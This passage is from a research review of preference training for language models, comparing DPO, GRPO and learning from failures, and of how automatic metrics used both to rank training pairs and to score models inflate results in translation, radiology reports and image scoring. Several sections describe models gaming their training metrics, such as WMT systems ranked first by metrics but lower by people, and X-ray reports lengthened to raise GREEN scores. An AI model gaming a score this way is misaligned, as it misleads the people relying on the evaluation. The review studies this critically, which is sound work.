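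On prompts from a different dataset, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers early in training, and the negative half moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. On prompts like those in training, the positive half produced most of the movement towards the final answers throughout, and the negative half did not clearly move the model in either direction.

The researchers tested whether each half is useful even while it moves the model away from its destination. The win rate fell when they dropped the negative half early or the positive half late. They conclude that each half usefully restrains the other.

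Their proposed improvement to DPO is hard to reconcile with this. It removes the negative half at first, then gradually restores it while phasing out the positive half, yet it beat standard DPO on all the models they tried. The schedule also doubles the weight of whichever half remains, and they chose its settings on validation data, so either difference could account for the result. The experiment supports the claim that both halves matter, but not any particular rule about when each one matters.

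### Who wrote the solutions

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of who wrote the training solutions from the effect of using rejected outputs. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new mathematics problems with solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models on them. They then had a fine-tuned model solve the same problems many times, kept its correct solutions, and trained the original model on those instead of the GPT-4 and Gemini solutions.

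Training on the self-written solutions worked about as well as training on twice as many problems with solutions from the stronger models. Part of this advantage came from having several solutions per problem, but the self-written set still led by more than a point when both sets had one solution per problem. Neither set contained rejected outputs, so they differed mainly in which model wrote the solutions. The original model already assigned higher probability to the self-written solutions, and Setlur and colleagues think training on them therefore required less memorisation.

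The translation results seem to conflict with this, because supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's translations into English scored 89.81, while fine-tuning on the model's own best samples scored 88.51. GPT-4's data probably gave the higher score because its translations were better. In mathematics, both sets of solutions had the right final answer, which left little room for the stronger model's solutions to be better, but a translation can always be improved.

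Setlur and colleagues next added incorrect solutions. Standard DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions did no better than supervised fine-tuning, even after they tuned β, because DPO lowers the probability of every step in an incorrect solution, including the good ones. Pang and colleagues found much the same when they used DPO without the supervised term.

They therefore looked for the step where a solution went wrong. For example, if most continuations from step 2 reach the right answer but none from step 3 do, the rejected output ends at step 3, so training no longer lowers the probability of the text that follows the mistake. Models trained on these pairs did as well as models trained with supervised fine-tuning on eight times as much data.

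That figure doesn't compare two losses on the same information. To locate the mistake, the pipeline samples many continuations and checks each one's final answer, which gives far more information about each solution than a single pass or fail. Setlur and colleagues also prove that, for step-level pairs drawn in a particular way, DPO has the same optimum as a form of reward-weighted regression that weights each step by how much it changes the chance of success. In principle, a weighted supervised loss could therefore use the same checks without any pairs.

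### Sampling again during training

Repeating the pipeline gives the model both more data and newer data. To separate the two effects, Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in their first round, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.1 to 74.8 percent. Running a second round with new samples instead raised it from 73.1 to 78.0 percent, so more pairs from the old model account for at most about a third of that gain. The second round also updated the reference model, so the rest may not be due to the new samples alone. Work reviewed in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) suggests that updating the reference model matters, since DPO with occasional resampling could beat DPO with constant resampling when the reference model was updated more often.

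In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much failed solutions contribute when new solutions are sampled throughout training. At each iteration, every method started from four solutions to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, except iterative DPO, which ran on separate code. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Method | Uses failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
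|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning with corrected weights | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |

The corrected weights account for changes in the policy between drawing a sample and training on it, and a cap keeps any one sample from dominating. GRPO already does this. In a comparison of GRPO with plain filtered fine-tuning, a gain of 4.0 points on the Qwen model would have appeared to come from training on failures, although 3.8 of those points could be gained without them.

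Training on the failures did have some effect. With successes alone, the model improved faster at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, by which point its outputs had become much less varied. GRPO, which also uses the failures, kept the outputs more varied and eventually performed better.

Xiong and colleagues argue that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mostly because it ignores problems on which every sample fails. On those problems, REINFORCE makes all the samples less likely and has no correct one to make more likely. Removing the problems helped REINFORCE a lot. However, subtracting the average score also gives them no weight, and doing so did not improve REINFORCE, so ignoring these problems can't be the whole explanation.

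A newer experiment reached a very different result. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with filtered fine-tuning on a counting task, using the same prompts and checker for both. The researchers fixed their hypotheses before training. GRPO led by 10.9 points on a curated set of prompts. In comparisons they added later, it led by 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on a mixed set.

Differences in how often the pipelines resampled could explain much of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues drew new samples for filtered fine-tuning at every iteration, whereas the main comparison in *Is it RL or Data?* gave it a single batch. Three rounds of resampling recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. More rounds might have recovered more, but nobody has tested that on the counting task. The failures could also account for the rest. The experiment used only one base model and updated only a small set of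 added parameters.

### Learning from failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one model only on its correct solutions and another only on its incorrect ones. Both models generated new solutions throughout training, eight per problem. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved a MATH problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded.

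| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Both, with successes at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

The model trained only on incorrect solutions came within a point of GRPO on single attempts. Training only on correct solutions also improved single attempts, but left more problems that the model never solved. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, training only on correct solutions did not improve it, while training only on incorrect ones again matched GRPO.

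Their explanation is about how training moves probability between outputs. Assume the four outputs in the running example are four possible next tokens, and that A and B are right. Pushing D down raises the raw scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so B gains most, then C, then A. Pushing A up lowers the others' scores in the same proportions, so B loses most even though it is also right.

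This difference applies to single updates and disappears on average. Training on successes maximises the pass rate, and training on failures minimises the failure rate. The two rates add up to 1, so with unlimited samples both methods would change the model in the same way. The difference in the results must come from using few samples and from details of the updates. If a model solves a problem seven times out of eight, training on successes makes those seven solutions more likely at the expense of correct ones that it happened not to sample. Over many rounds, that can narrow the model to a few solutions. Training on failures only makes the one failed attempt less likely, and it makes no further updates once the model stops failing.

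*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) disputes how general the finding is. Its experiments also show that training on failures preserves variety, but on a Qwen mathematics model with 32 attempts, this training did no better than DAPO, another reinforcement learning method. The researchers conclude that the advantage is limited to certain models and that training needs both kinds of sample. The choice of model could well explain the disagreement. Making wrong answers less likely works only if the model already gives the right ones a fair probability, and Zhu, Xia and colleagues recommend their method for models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen.

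### Which factor each experiment isolates

SLiC-HF also compared a ranking loss with more fine-tuning on the best samples, and people much preferred the summaries from the ranking loss. However, its ranking model was trained on people's choices, while the experiments in the table mostly used automatic scores.

| Experiment | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Rejected outputs, with no reference model | A gain of 0.4 to 0.8 points when any source could win; a large loss when the human translation always won |
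| Pang and colleagues | Rejected outputs and reference model together | A gain of 0.9 to 7.9 points, but only with a supervised term |
| Zhu, Wang and colleagues | Reference model, added to supervised training | Recovered roughly half or more of the gap to a form of DPO |
| *Understanding Negative Learning* | Either half of DPO, at different stages | Removing the negative half early or the positive half late did harm |
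| Setlur and colleagues | Who wrote the solutions | Self-written solutions were worth about twice the data |
| Pang and colleagues | New samples instead of more old ones | 78.0 percent against 74.8 |
| *Is it RL or Data?* | Three rounds of sampling for filtered fine-tuning | Recovered about 30 percent of GRPO's lead |
| Xiong and colleagues | Failures, with constant resampling | GRPO led by 0.2 and 0.8 points |
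| Zhu, Xia and colleagues | Successes only or failures only, with constant resampling | Failures alone nearly matched GRPO and kept more variety |

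## When the ranking metric also measures success

Many of the results in the last section are automatic scores. In the translation experiment, xCOMET-QE both ranked most of the training pairs and scored the finished models. Training on pairs that a metric ranked should raise that metric's score whether or not the outputs get better, so a gain may show only that the model learned to produce outputs the metric scores highly.

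Testing on new inputs doesn't solve this, because a metric makes the same kinds of error on new inputs as on old ones. Suppose a translation's score is its true quality plus an error, such as a bonus for literal wording. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance across a model's samples, then on average half of the top-scoring sample's lead over the others is quality and half is error. Drawing 32 samples instead of four increases the lead but doesn't change the split. A model trained on these top samples can learn both the quality and the error, and both will raise its score on the same metric.

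The word "preference" makes this circularity harder to notice. "Training on BLEURT rankings raised BLEURT scores" sounds circular, while "preference training improved translation quality" sounds as if people approved of the result. *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that estimates translation quality in place of human judges. People did evaluate the trained system, which supports the claim in the title, but readers can't learn that from the title itself.

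Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, who collected the Reddit comparisons that SLiC-HF later used, reported an early test of this problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used either ROUGE or a reward model trained on people's choices to pick the top summary from larger and larger batches, then asked people to judge the summaries they picked. Quality peaked at a smaller batch size and a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model. But when they optimised a policy too hard against the reward model, people liked the summaries less even as the predicted score rose.

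### Metric interference in translation

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines *metric interference* as using the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct if the metric picks among finished outputs, and indirect if it affects the model's weights through the training data or the loss. Training on metric-ranked pairs is indirect interference. The paper tests one case of each kind, but not preference training.

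For the indirect case, they trained a small language model on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for having the highest scores on one of three metrics. The table shows English–Chinese results. MetricX counts errors, so lower is better.

| Training examples | CometKiwi | xCOMET-QE | MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| Highest by CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
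| Highest by xCOMET-QE | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| Highest by MetricX-QE | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

On each metric, the best-scoring model was the one trained on data selected by that metric. Every filtered model also scored better than the model trained on randomly selected data on all three metrics, so filtering probably helped, but these scores can't show which filter is best.

The direct case used *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. The model writes several translations, here 20, and a metric scores each one against the others as if those were known answers. The system outputs the translation with the highest average score.

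| Metric that picked the translation | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

COMET and BLEURT are both neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Picking with either metric raised that metric's score by more than a point and slightly lowered the other's.

chrF measures overlap, so it penalises good rewording, and the drop in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Pombal and colleagues therefore replaced the seven-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion one, an improvement that involved no metric. COMET and chrF then moved in the same direction for more than 70 percent of translations. When the researchers used COMET to pick the translations, that fell to about 63 percent, and about a third of translations gained on COMET while losing on chrF. Even where chrF didn't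 change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Without interference, a difference that large between two systems would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95 percent of the time. The researchers found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

A common precaution is to train with one metric and evaluate with another. This works only if the two metrics make different errors. Most learned metrics have similar architectures and training data, and COMET and BLEURT correlate at 0.75 on individual translations. Picking translations with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in the same way as picking them with COMET, but less. In the other three translation directions, the learned metrics all rated the picked translations as better, which could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

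The researchers then examined a system that had used COMET to pick its translations for a 2024 competition. It came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to people. The researchers measured how well each metric agreed with people when comparing this system with its strongest rivals, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. COMET reached 0.678, MetricX 0.652 and xCOMET 0.648, so replacing the compromised metric with another learned one did not improve agreement. ChrF, the metric least related to COMET, did worst at 0.456. The researchers' own correction uses the scores of several other metrics to predict what COMET's score would have been without interference. It reached 0.685, a very small gain over COMET.

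Language models used as judges have the same problem. When the judge model Prometheus 2 picked the translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Pombal and colleagues expect indirect interference to be weaker than direct interference, and the filtering experiment is consistent with that. We therefore can't tell from their numbers how much preference training inflates a score.

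### Two rankings of the same systems

The yearly competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) shows what happens outside a controlled experiment. In 2025 the organisers published two rankings of the same systems. The first, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), averaged three learned metrics and two judge models for most language pairs. The organisers warned that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to pick their outputs, and that some entrants had optimised for the metrics in the average. They combined five scorers to reduce the bias, but acknowledged that learned metrics correlate with one another and that some entrants had also trained on judge models.

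*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later gave the official ranking. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the systems whose rank changed. A range means that the human scores did not clearly separate the systems in it. The human ranking counts the professional translation as an entrant.

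| System | Tuning and selection | Language pair | Place by metrics | Place by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Reinforcement learning on xCOMET-XXL and a judge model | English–Japanese | 1 | 8–12 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Same | English–Icelandic | 1 | 5 |
| In2x | Further pretraining; a metric picks outputs | Japanese–Chinese | 2 | 10–13 |
| Claude-4 | None for the competition | English–Russian | 12 | 3–5 |
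| Algharb | Supervised and contrastive tuning; a metric picks outputs | English–Chinese | 4 | 1 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automated metrics in every language pair but one. In the human ranking, its range of ranks included first place only for Italian and Korean. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that its training signal may explain the difference, because the preliminary metric ranking used a smaller version of xCOMET and the same judging prompt with other models. The English–Czech scores fit this explanation, since Shy-hunyuan-MT scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three learned metrics but lower with both judge models and the human annotators.

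Interference can't explain everything. In Egyptian Arabic, metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but human raters gave it only 3.2 out of 100. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and metrics that don't check the target language would miss this mistake in any system. For Maasai, the preliminary ranking used only chrF++, which is not among Shy-hunyuan-MT's reported training signals, yet the system still came first in that ranking and sixth in the human one. Algharb used a metric to pick its outputs, but it placed higher in the human ranking than in the metric ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT was also a good system. With seven billion parameters, it was the best entrant in ten language pairs among open models of up to 20 billion. Training on metrics may well have improved it, but by less than the metrics indicated.

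Two entries in the results come closer to a before-and-after comparison. The organisers entered the general model Command A, and its developers entered CommandA-WMT, a version with contrastive or preference tuning that also uses a metric to pick its outputs. Lower is better in the metric ranking, and higher is better in the human scores.

| Language pair | Metric rank: original | Metric rank: tuned | Human score: original | Human score: tuned |
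|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The metrics favoured the tuned version in all six languages. People clearly favoured it in the first three, showed no clear preference in Italian, and favoured the original in German and Arabic. The Arabic result again has to do with dialect, but the German one does not. Someone who saw only the metric ranking could not have known that the tuning helped in Czech and hurt in German.

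Metrics have since become less useful for strong systems in general. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often scorers picked the translation that people scored highest from eight translations of each English–Chinese passage in the 2025 competition. Guessing would pick it 12.5 percent of the time. A large version of CometKiwi picked it 14.1 percent of the time, and the judge model Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing translations two at a time, 20.2 percent. The difficulty is partly due to noise in the human scores, which correlated at only 0.23 between annotators on passages that every English–Chinese annotator scored. But if a metric can barely rank good translations from different systems, it may do no better with several samples from one good model, and the resulting "preference pairs" would then reflect little of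 what people prefer.

Translation developers have started to respond. *North Small Translate*, a 2026 Cohere paper, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge because xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human evaluation well. This helps only as long as nobody trains on the same judge or a closely related model, and Wu and colleagues already used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose the translations they submitted in 2026. WMT went further and announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) that people would evaluate every system, without first using a metric to select which ones.

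### When the model's translation beats the known one

A translation model may be tested with a different metric from the one used to rank translations for its training. If both metrics use the same reference translations, training and testing still assume that a translation closer to the reference is better.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, show how often that assumption now fails. Professional annotators in several WMT campaigns marked errors in both human and machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the four human translations across three pairs placed second, sixth, eighth and ninth. Depending on the pair, between 19 and 87 percent of the human-translated segments contained at least one error. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (October 2026) also found that machine systems now surpass the human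 translation on accuracy.

Kim and colleagues tested how metrics handle flawed known answers by introducing errors into known translations and scoring unchanged machine translations against the flawed versions. A good metric should give a lower score, or at least not a higher one, when the known translation is wrong. When they replaced names with other names, xCOMET gave a higher score in 27 percent of segments and MetricX in 23 percent. Among the segments with the fewest swaps, which most resemble real errors, the figures were 38 and 30 percent. The swaps also changed how the metrics ranked nine translation systems. ChrF reversed up to 8 of the 36 comparisons between systems, while xCOMET and MetricX reversed at most 3.

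The reported average rise of 43 chrF points with swapped names is hard to believe, because changing a name in the known answer should normally reduce its overlap with a correct translation. GPT-5.5 wrote the altered versions and may have changed more than the names.

Naturally occurring errors give weaker evidence. Correct human translations averaged 59.9 chrF when scored against a second human translation that was also free of errors, and 52.2 when the second translation had errors. But CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference translation, also gave lower scores to the segments with the flawed second translation, so those segments may be harder to translate.

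Suppose the known translation of the postponed-meeting sentence in the training data wrongly says "Monday". Word overlap then ranks the model's "Monday" version above its correct "Friday" version, and training on that pair teaches the model the error. If the translators made similar errors in the test set, the model's score would rise as it learned to reproduce them. The division between known answers and model outputs is also becoming less clear. WMT said that any known translations for its 2026 task on scoring translations would be machine output that people had edited or programs had selected.

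### Radiology reports that got longer

*CheXalign*, the chest X-ray pipeline from the first section, applies the same approach to a task where expert feedback is very expensive. Hein and colleagues sampled four reports per X-ray from the model CheXagent, scored them against a radiologist's report, and paired the highest-scoring report with the lowest. They scored with either GREEN, a judge model made for radiology, or the general-purpose BERTScore. The paper's title describes this as preference fine-tuning "without human feedback".

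When GREEN ranked the reports, the chosen ones were slightly longer than the rejected ones, by 6.9 percent on average. CheXagent's reports averaged 56 words before DPO training, close to the radiologists' average of 58. The DPO model with the highest GREEN score averaged 140. Most of the extra text repeated findings already in the report, in the same or similar words.

Hein and colleagues therefore defined a length-corrected score:

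GREEN / max(length of the report ÷ length of the radiologist's report, 1)

The corrected score halves the GREEN score of a report twice as long as the radiologist's, but gives no bonus to a shorter one. Using it to choose among training settings brought the DPO model's average report down to 69 words. To save computing time, the training pairs were not re-ranked with the corrected score, so they still pushed the model towards longer reports.

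The table gives test results for CheXagent before and after DPO. The last column is an average of scores from CheXbert, a program that checks whether the model's report and the radiologist's match on 14 labels, such as fracture or pneumonia.

| Metric that ranked the pairs | GREEN | BERTScore | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on pairs | 0.249 | 0.856 | 47.9 |
| GREEN | 0.325 | 0.862 | 51.4 |
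| BERTScore | 0.285 | 0.869 | 53.7 |

As in translation, the model trained on each metric's rankings scored highest on that metric. CheXbert was not used to rank pairs, and both kinds of training improved CheXbert scores, which is good evidence that some of the gain was real. By CheXbert, BERTScore's rankings produced a better model than GREEN's, although GREEN is the more specialised metric. Training may have over-optimised GREEN. With CheXagent-2, a stronger starting model, the gains were much smaller. The CheXbert average rose from 55.1 to 56.4 with GREEN's pairs and fell to 55.0 with BERTScore's.

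CheXbert is independent of the ranking metrics, but it still compares a model's report with the radiologist's. If the radiologist missed a fracture, a model that found it would lose points on all three measures. A second dataset tested the models on new patients from a different hospital setting, but with the same kinds of comparison. Tests on six other tasks, such as answering questions about X-rays, showed that training had not damaged the model's other abilities, but they provide little evidence about the quality of its reports. The only human check was by one radiologist, who marked correct and incorrect statements in reports on three cases. In the example that Hein and colleagues describe in most detail, training on GREEN's pairs had fixed two errors. In these three cases, GREEN seemed to be the better metric for ranking, contrary to the CheXbert result for CheXagent. Hein and colleagues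 think a larger study with radiologists is necessary.

### Exact answers

A defender of metric-ranked training can reply that these are problems with approximate metrics. If a check is complete, meaning that passing it is the whole goal, using it for both training and testing is harmless. For example, if the goal is to give the right final number in arithmetic problems, a model that does so on more new problems has improved, and adding text to a wrong answer doesn't make it pass.

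The reply is right about such cases, which is a good reason to trust the accuracy figures in the mathematics experiments more than the translation scores. But few checks are complete in this sense. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and if it guesses among four multiple-choice options, it will be right a quarter of the time. A program that only stores the sorted versions of five lists will pass a unit test that uses those lists, even though it can't sort. New lists would expose that program because they test cases the old ones left out, but new math problems would not expose faulty reasoning that usually leads to the right number.

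A higher exact-match score also doesn't show that people prefer the new solutions, and many tasks have no exact answer to check. Hein and colleagues suggest developing verification functions for radiology reports and using them for reinforcement learning. An obvious candidate would check CheXbert's 14 labels, and repeating a finding would no longer raise the score. But a report could match every label and still name the wrong rib as fractured.

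## Whose judgments a metric carries into training

Someone chose CheXbert's 14 labels, and someone else might have added the position of a fracture. A fixed metric ranks outputs without asking anyone, but people shaped it beforehand, so its rankings do carry human judgments into training. In the first example, where BLEURT ranked 32 translations of each sentence, at least four groups had a say:

- The translators wrote the known answers and chose how to phrase them.
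- Raters scored other translations, and BLEURT learned to predict their scores.
- BLEURT's designers decided which ratings to use and how to turn them into one number.
- The researchers who trained the translation model chose BLEURT over other metrics and decided which score gaps were too small to count.

Nobody in the pipeline read the two translations and reported which they liked better, although the phrase "human preferences" suggests that someone did. The raters whose scores were used to fit the metric come closest, but they judged other texts. A metric like BLEU isn't fitted to ratings, so it involves no raters, and the choices of designers and researchers count for more.

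### Radiologists' preferences without radiologists

Two papers on writing chest X-ray reports show how far the phrase can drift from the people it names. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization*, start from the reasonable idea that radiologists want different things. Some may care most about fluent text and others about clinical accuracy. The researchers therefore give the model a *preference vector* along with the X-ray. It contains one weight for each metric, the weights add up to 1, and the reward for a report is

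weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

Each score compares the model's report with the one a radiologist wrote. During training, a program draws the weights at random, and reinforcement learning trains the model to raise the weighted score. Afterwards, a user can change the weights and get a different report without retraining the model.

On the first of their two datasets, the metrics were BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, which both measure word overlap with the known report. A radiologist would probably have no preference between them. The weights also made little difference. Moving all the weight from BLEU-1 to ROUGE-L lowered the BLEU-1 score from 0.548 to 0.531 and raised the ROUGE-L score from 0.413 to 0.415.

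The second dataset gives a more meaningful choice, between BLEU-1 and an F1 score for agreement on CheXbert's labels. Moving all the weight to the labels lowered BLEU-1 from 0.416 to 0.392 and raised F1 from 0.316 to 0.353. (The paper's text reports a rise from 0.363 to 0.436, but its table gives those numbers for precision.)

BLEU-1 is a poor stand-in for a radiologist who values fluency because it counts single words in any order, so shuffling a report's words would not change its score. In the example that Xiao and colleagues discuss, the report written with all the weight on word overlap left out the patient's mildly enlarged heart, which the known report mentions. Even a radiologist who strongly prefers fluent text would probably not want that omission.

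The experiments tested whether the model follows the weights, and it does. The paper describes no radiologist who set a weight or judged a report, yet it claims to be the first study to align such a model with human preferences. It even criticizes a rival model, MAN, for lacking a preference vector. MAN had a higher F1 score, 0.389, but the paper says it "cannot adapt to the preferences of radiologists".

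A second paper by Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation*, replaces reinforcement learning with a DPO-style loss on pairs. It uses three metrics: GREEN; RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical findings a program extracts from two reports; and RadCliQ, which combines several other scores. Each metric supplies 10,000 pairs. The weights again represent radiologists' differing inclinations, but they come from a fixed grid from 0.2 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2. The researchers explain that rankings from radiologists would be prohibitively expensive and that the metrics correlate strongly with radiologists' evaluations.

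The researchers pair reports from different patients because the model is too small to write varied reports for one X-ray. They group patients whose reports have the same CheXbert labels. The highest-scoring reports in each group become the chosen outputs, and a program draws each rejected output at random from the rest of the group. The metric scored the rejected report against the known report for its own patient. Neither a person nor the metric compared the two reports as descriptions of the same X-ray.

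The table shows the results on the larger dataset after three rounds of training. A lower RadCliQ score is better.

| Weights | RadCliQ | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on pairs | 2.77 | 0.227 | 0.289 |
| All on RadCliQ | 2.54 | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| All on RadGraph F1 | 2.65 | 0.273 | 0.324 |
| All on GREEN | 2.66 | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| Equal | 2.61 | 0.254 | 0.327 |

Each metric improved most when it had all the weight. But GREEN made nearly two thirds of its largest gain even when all the weight was on RadCliQ, so a large part of the improvement didn't depend on whose preferences the weights were meant to represent. The three metrics also overlap. RadCliQ is a weighted sum of four scores, one of them based on RadGraph, and its weights were fitted to errors that people had marked in reports. This is the only place in the pipeline where human judgments set any weights,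 yet RadCliQ enters the preference vector as one of three preferences.

When comparing their model with rivals, both papers also use its best score on each metric, whichever weights produced it. No single radiologist's weights would give all of those scores.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the metrics may not match what clinicians need. A small study could test the central claim by asking radiologists to choose among reports written with different weights, then checking whether each radiologist kept favouring similar weights and whether those weights differed between radiologists. Until someone does this, "metric weights" would be a more accurate name than "preferences".

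### Whose taste an image scorer learned

Metrics that learn from ratings have a better claim to represent people, but which people they represent depends on who gave the ratings. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) investigates this for the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how attractive an image is without comparing it to a known answer. Stability AI trained early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on images selected with the predictor, and researchers often use the predictor to grade generated images.

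To find out whose judgments the scores reflected, Taylor and colleagues searched blog posts, code, datasets and an unlisted video whose link they found in an old chat message. The predictor was trained on three sets of ratings.

| Dataset | Images | Median ratings per image | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 201 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
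| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

In the second dataset, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87 percent of the ratings. The photographers judged each picture as an entry on a contest theme, while the volunteers judged each image on its own. The photographers never agreed to this use of their votes. Christoph Schuhmann, who founded the nonprofit LAION, built the predictor alone and said in the video that he included each dataset once because that best suited his "subjective taste".

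Taylor and colleagues then examined which images score 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality. They used three collections: about 1.2 billion web images that the predictor had already scored, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt.

Among the web images, those with captions mentioning women scored above the threshold more often than chance would predict, and those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people did so less often. Only 177 of the museum images reached 6.5. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. On WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by the French cityscape painter Edouard Cortès reached the threshold, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

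The museum result is difficult to interpret because culture and medium overlap. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts scored 6.5 or higher, and none of the 6,887 from the medieval department did. The predictor evidently gives low scores to pictures of objects wherever they come from, as Taylor and colleagues partly acknowledge. The WikiArt results are clearer evidence, and there the scores vary with realism. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is better described as measuring photorealism, and they recommend that developers use such descriptive measures instead of claiming to measure quality for everyone.

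The link between the raters and the scores is plausible, since about 60 percent of the training images came from the photography site. But nobody retrained the predictor on other people's ratings to see whether the pattern changed. The researchers also say the predictor was designed to one man's taste, which seems too strong. Schuhmann chose the design and the datasets, but contest photographers supplied the great majority of the ratings.

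### Testing the scorer as well as its history

A list of raters can suggest what a scorer will favour, but only a test can show it, and the test can mislead. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested four image scorers, including the LAION predictor, for a bias towards lighter or darker skin. In photographs of 210 real faces, Xu lightened or darkened only the skin, in small steps, so that background and pose could not affect the comparison.

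The LAION predictor gave the unaltered photographs the highest or nearly the highest scores, and scored versions with lighter or darker skin lower. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores by a similar amount. On real faces, the predictor mostly penalised altered pictures and showed little preference for a skin tone.

On computer-generated faces, the predictor scored darker skin clearly higher, and the effect was 6.5 times as large as the small opposite effect on real faces. A researcher who tested only generated faces would have reported a strong bias that nearly disappears in photographs.

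This doesn't contradict the findings about captions and museum collections, which Xu did not test, and Xu cites the conclusion about photorealism as support. It also doesn't show that the other scorers are unbiased. When Xu selected the highest-scoring of four versions of a real face, HPSv2 shifted the selection slightly towards lighter skin and PickScore slightly towards darker. Xu also describes a 2026 audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, who used matched sets of images that differed in race or gender. After they optimised images for ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80 percent of the Black subjects as White.

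PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all learned from human preferences between images, so they have the strongest claim to the name "preference learning". Yet PickScore gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the sharp originals, although the people who supplied its training data probably didn't like blur. A learned metric therefore carries into training some errors the network made in generalising from people's judgments, along with the judgments themselves.

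### Opinions in reward models

A similar question arises for RLHF reward models. They are trained on comparisons that people made, but the term "human preferences" doesn't identify those people. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions seven openly available reward models reflect. One set of 493 questions came from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into shares that add up to 1, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. An alignment of 1 means the shares match exactly.

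The level of alignment depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models aligned most closely with people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group hardly improved alignment. In a separate test, one model, UltraRM, consistently gave higher scores to stereotyped statements than to ones that contradicted the stereotype.

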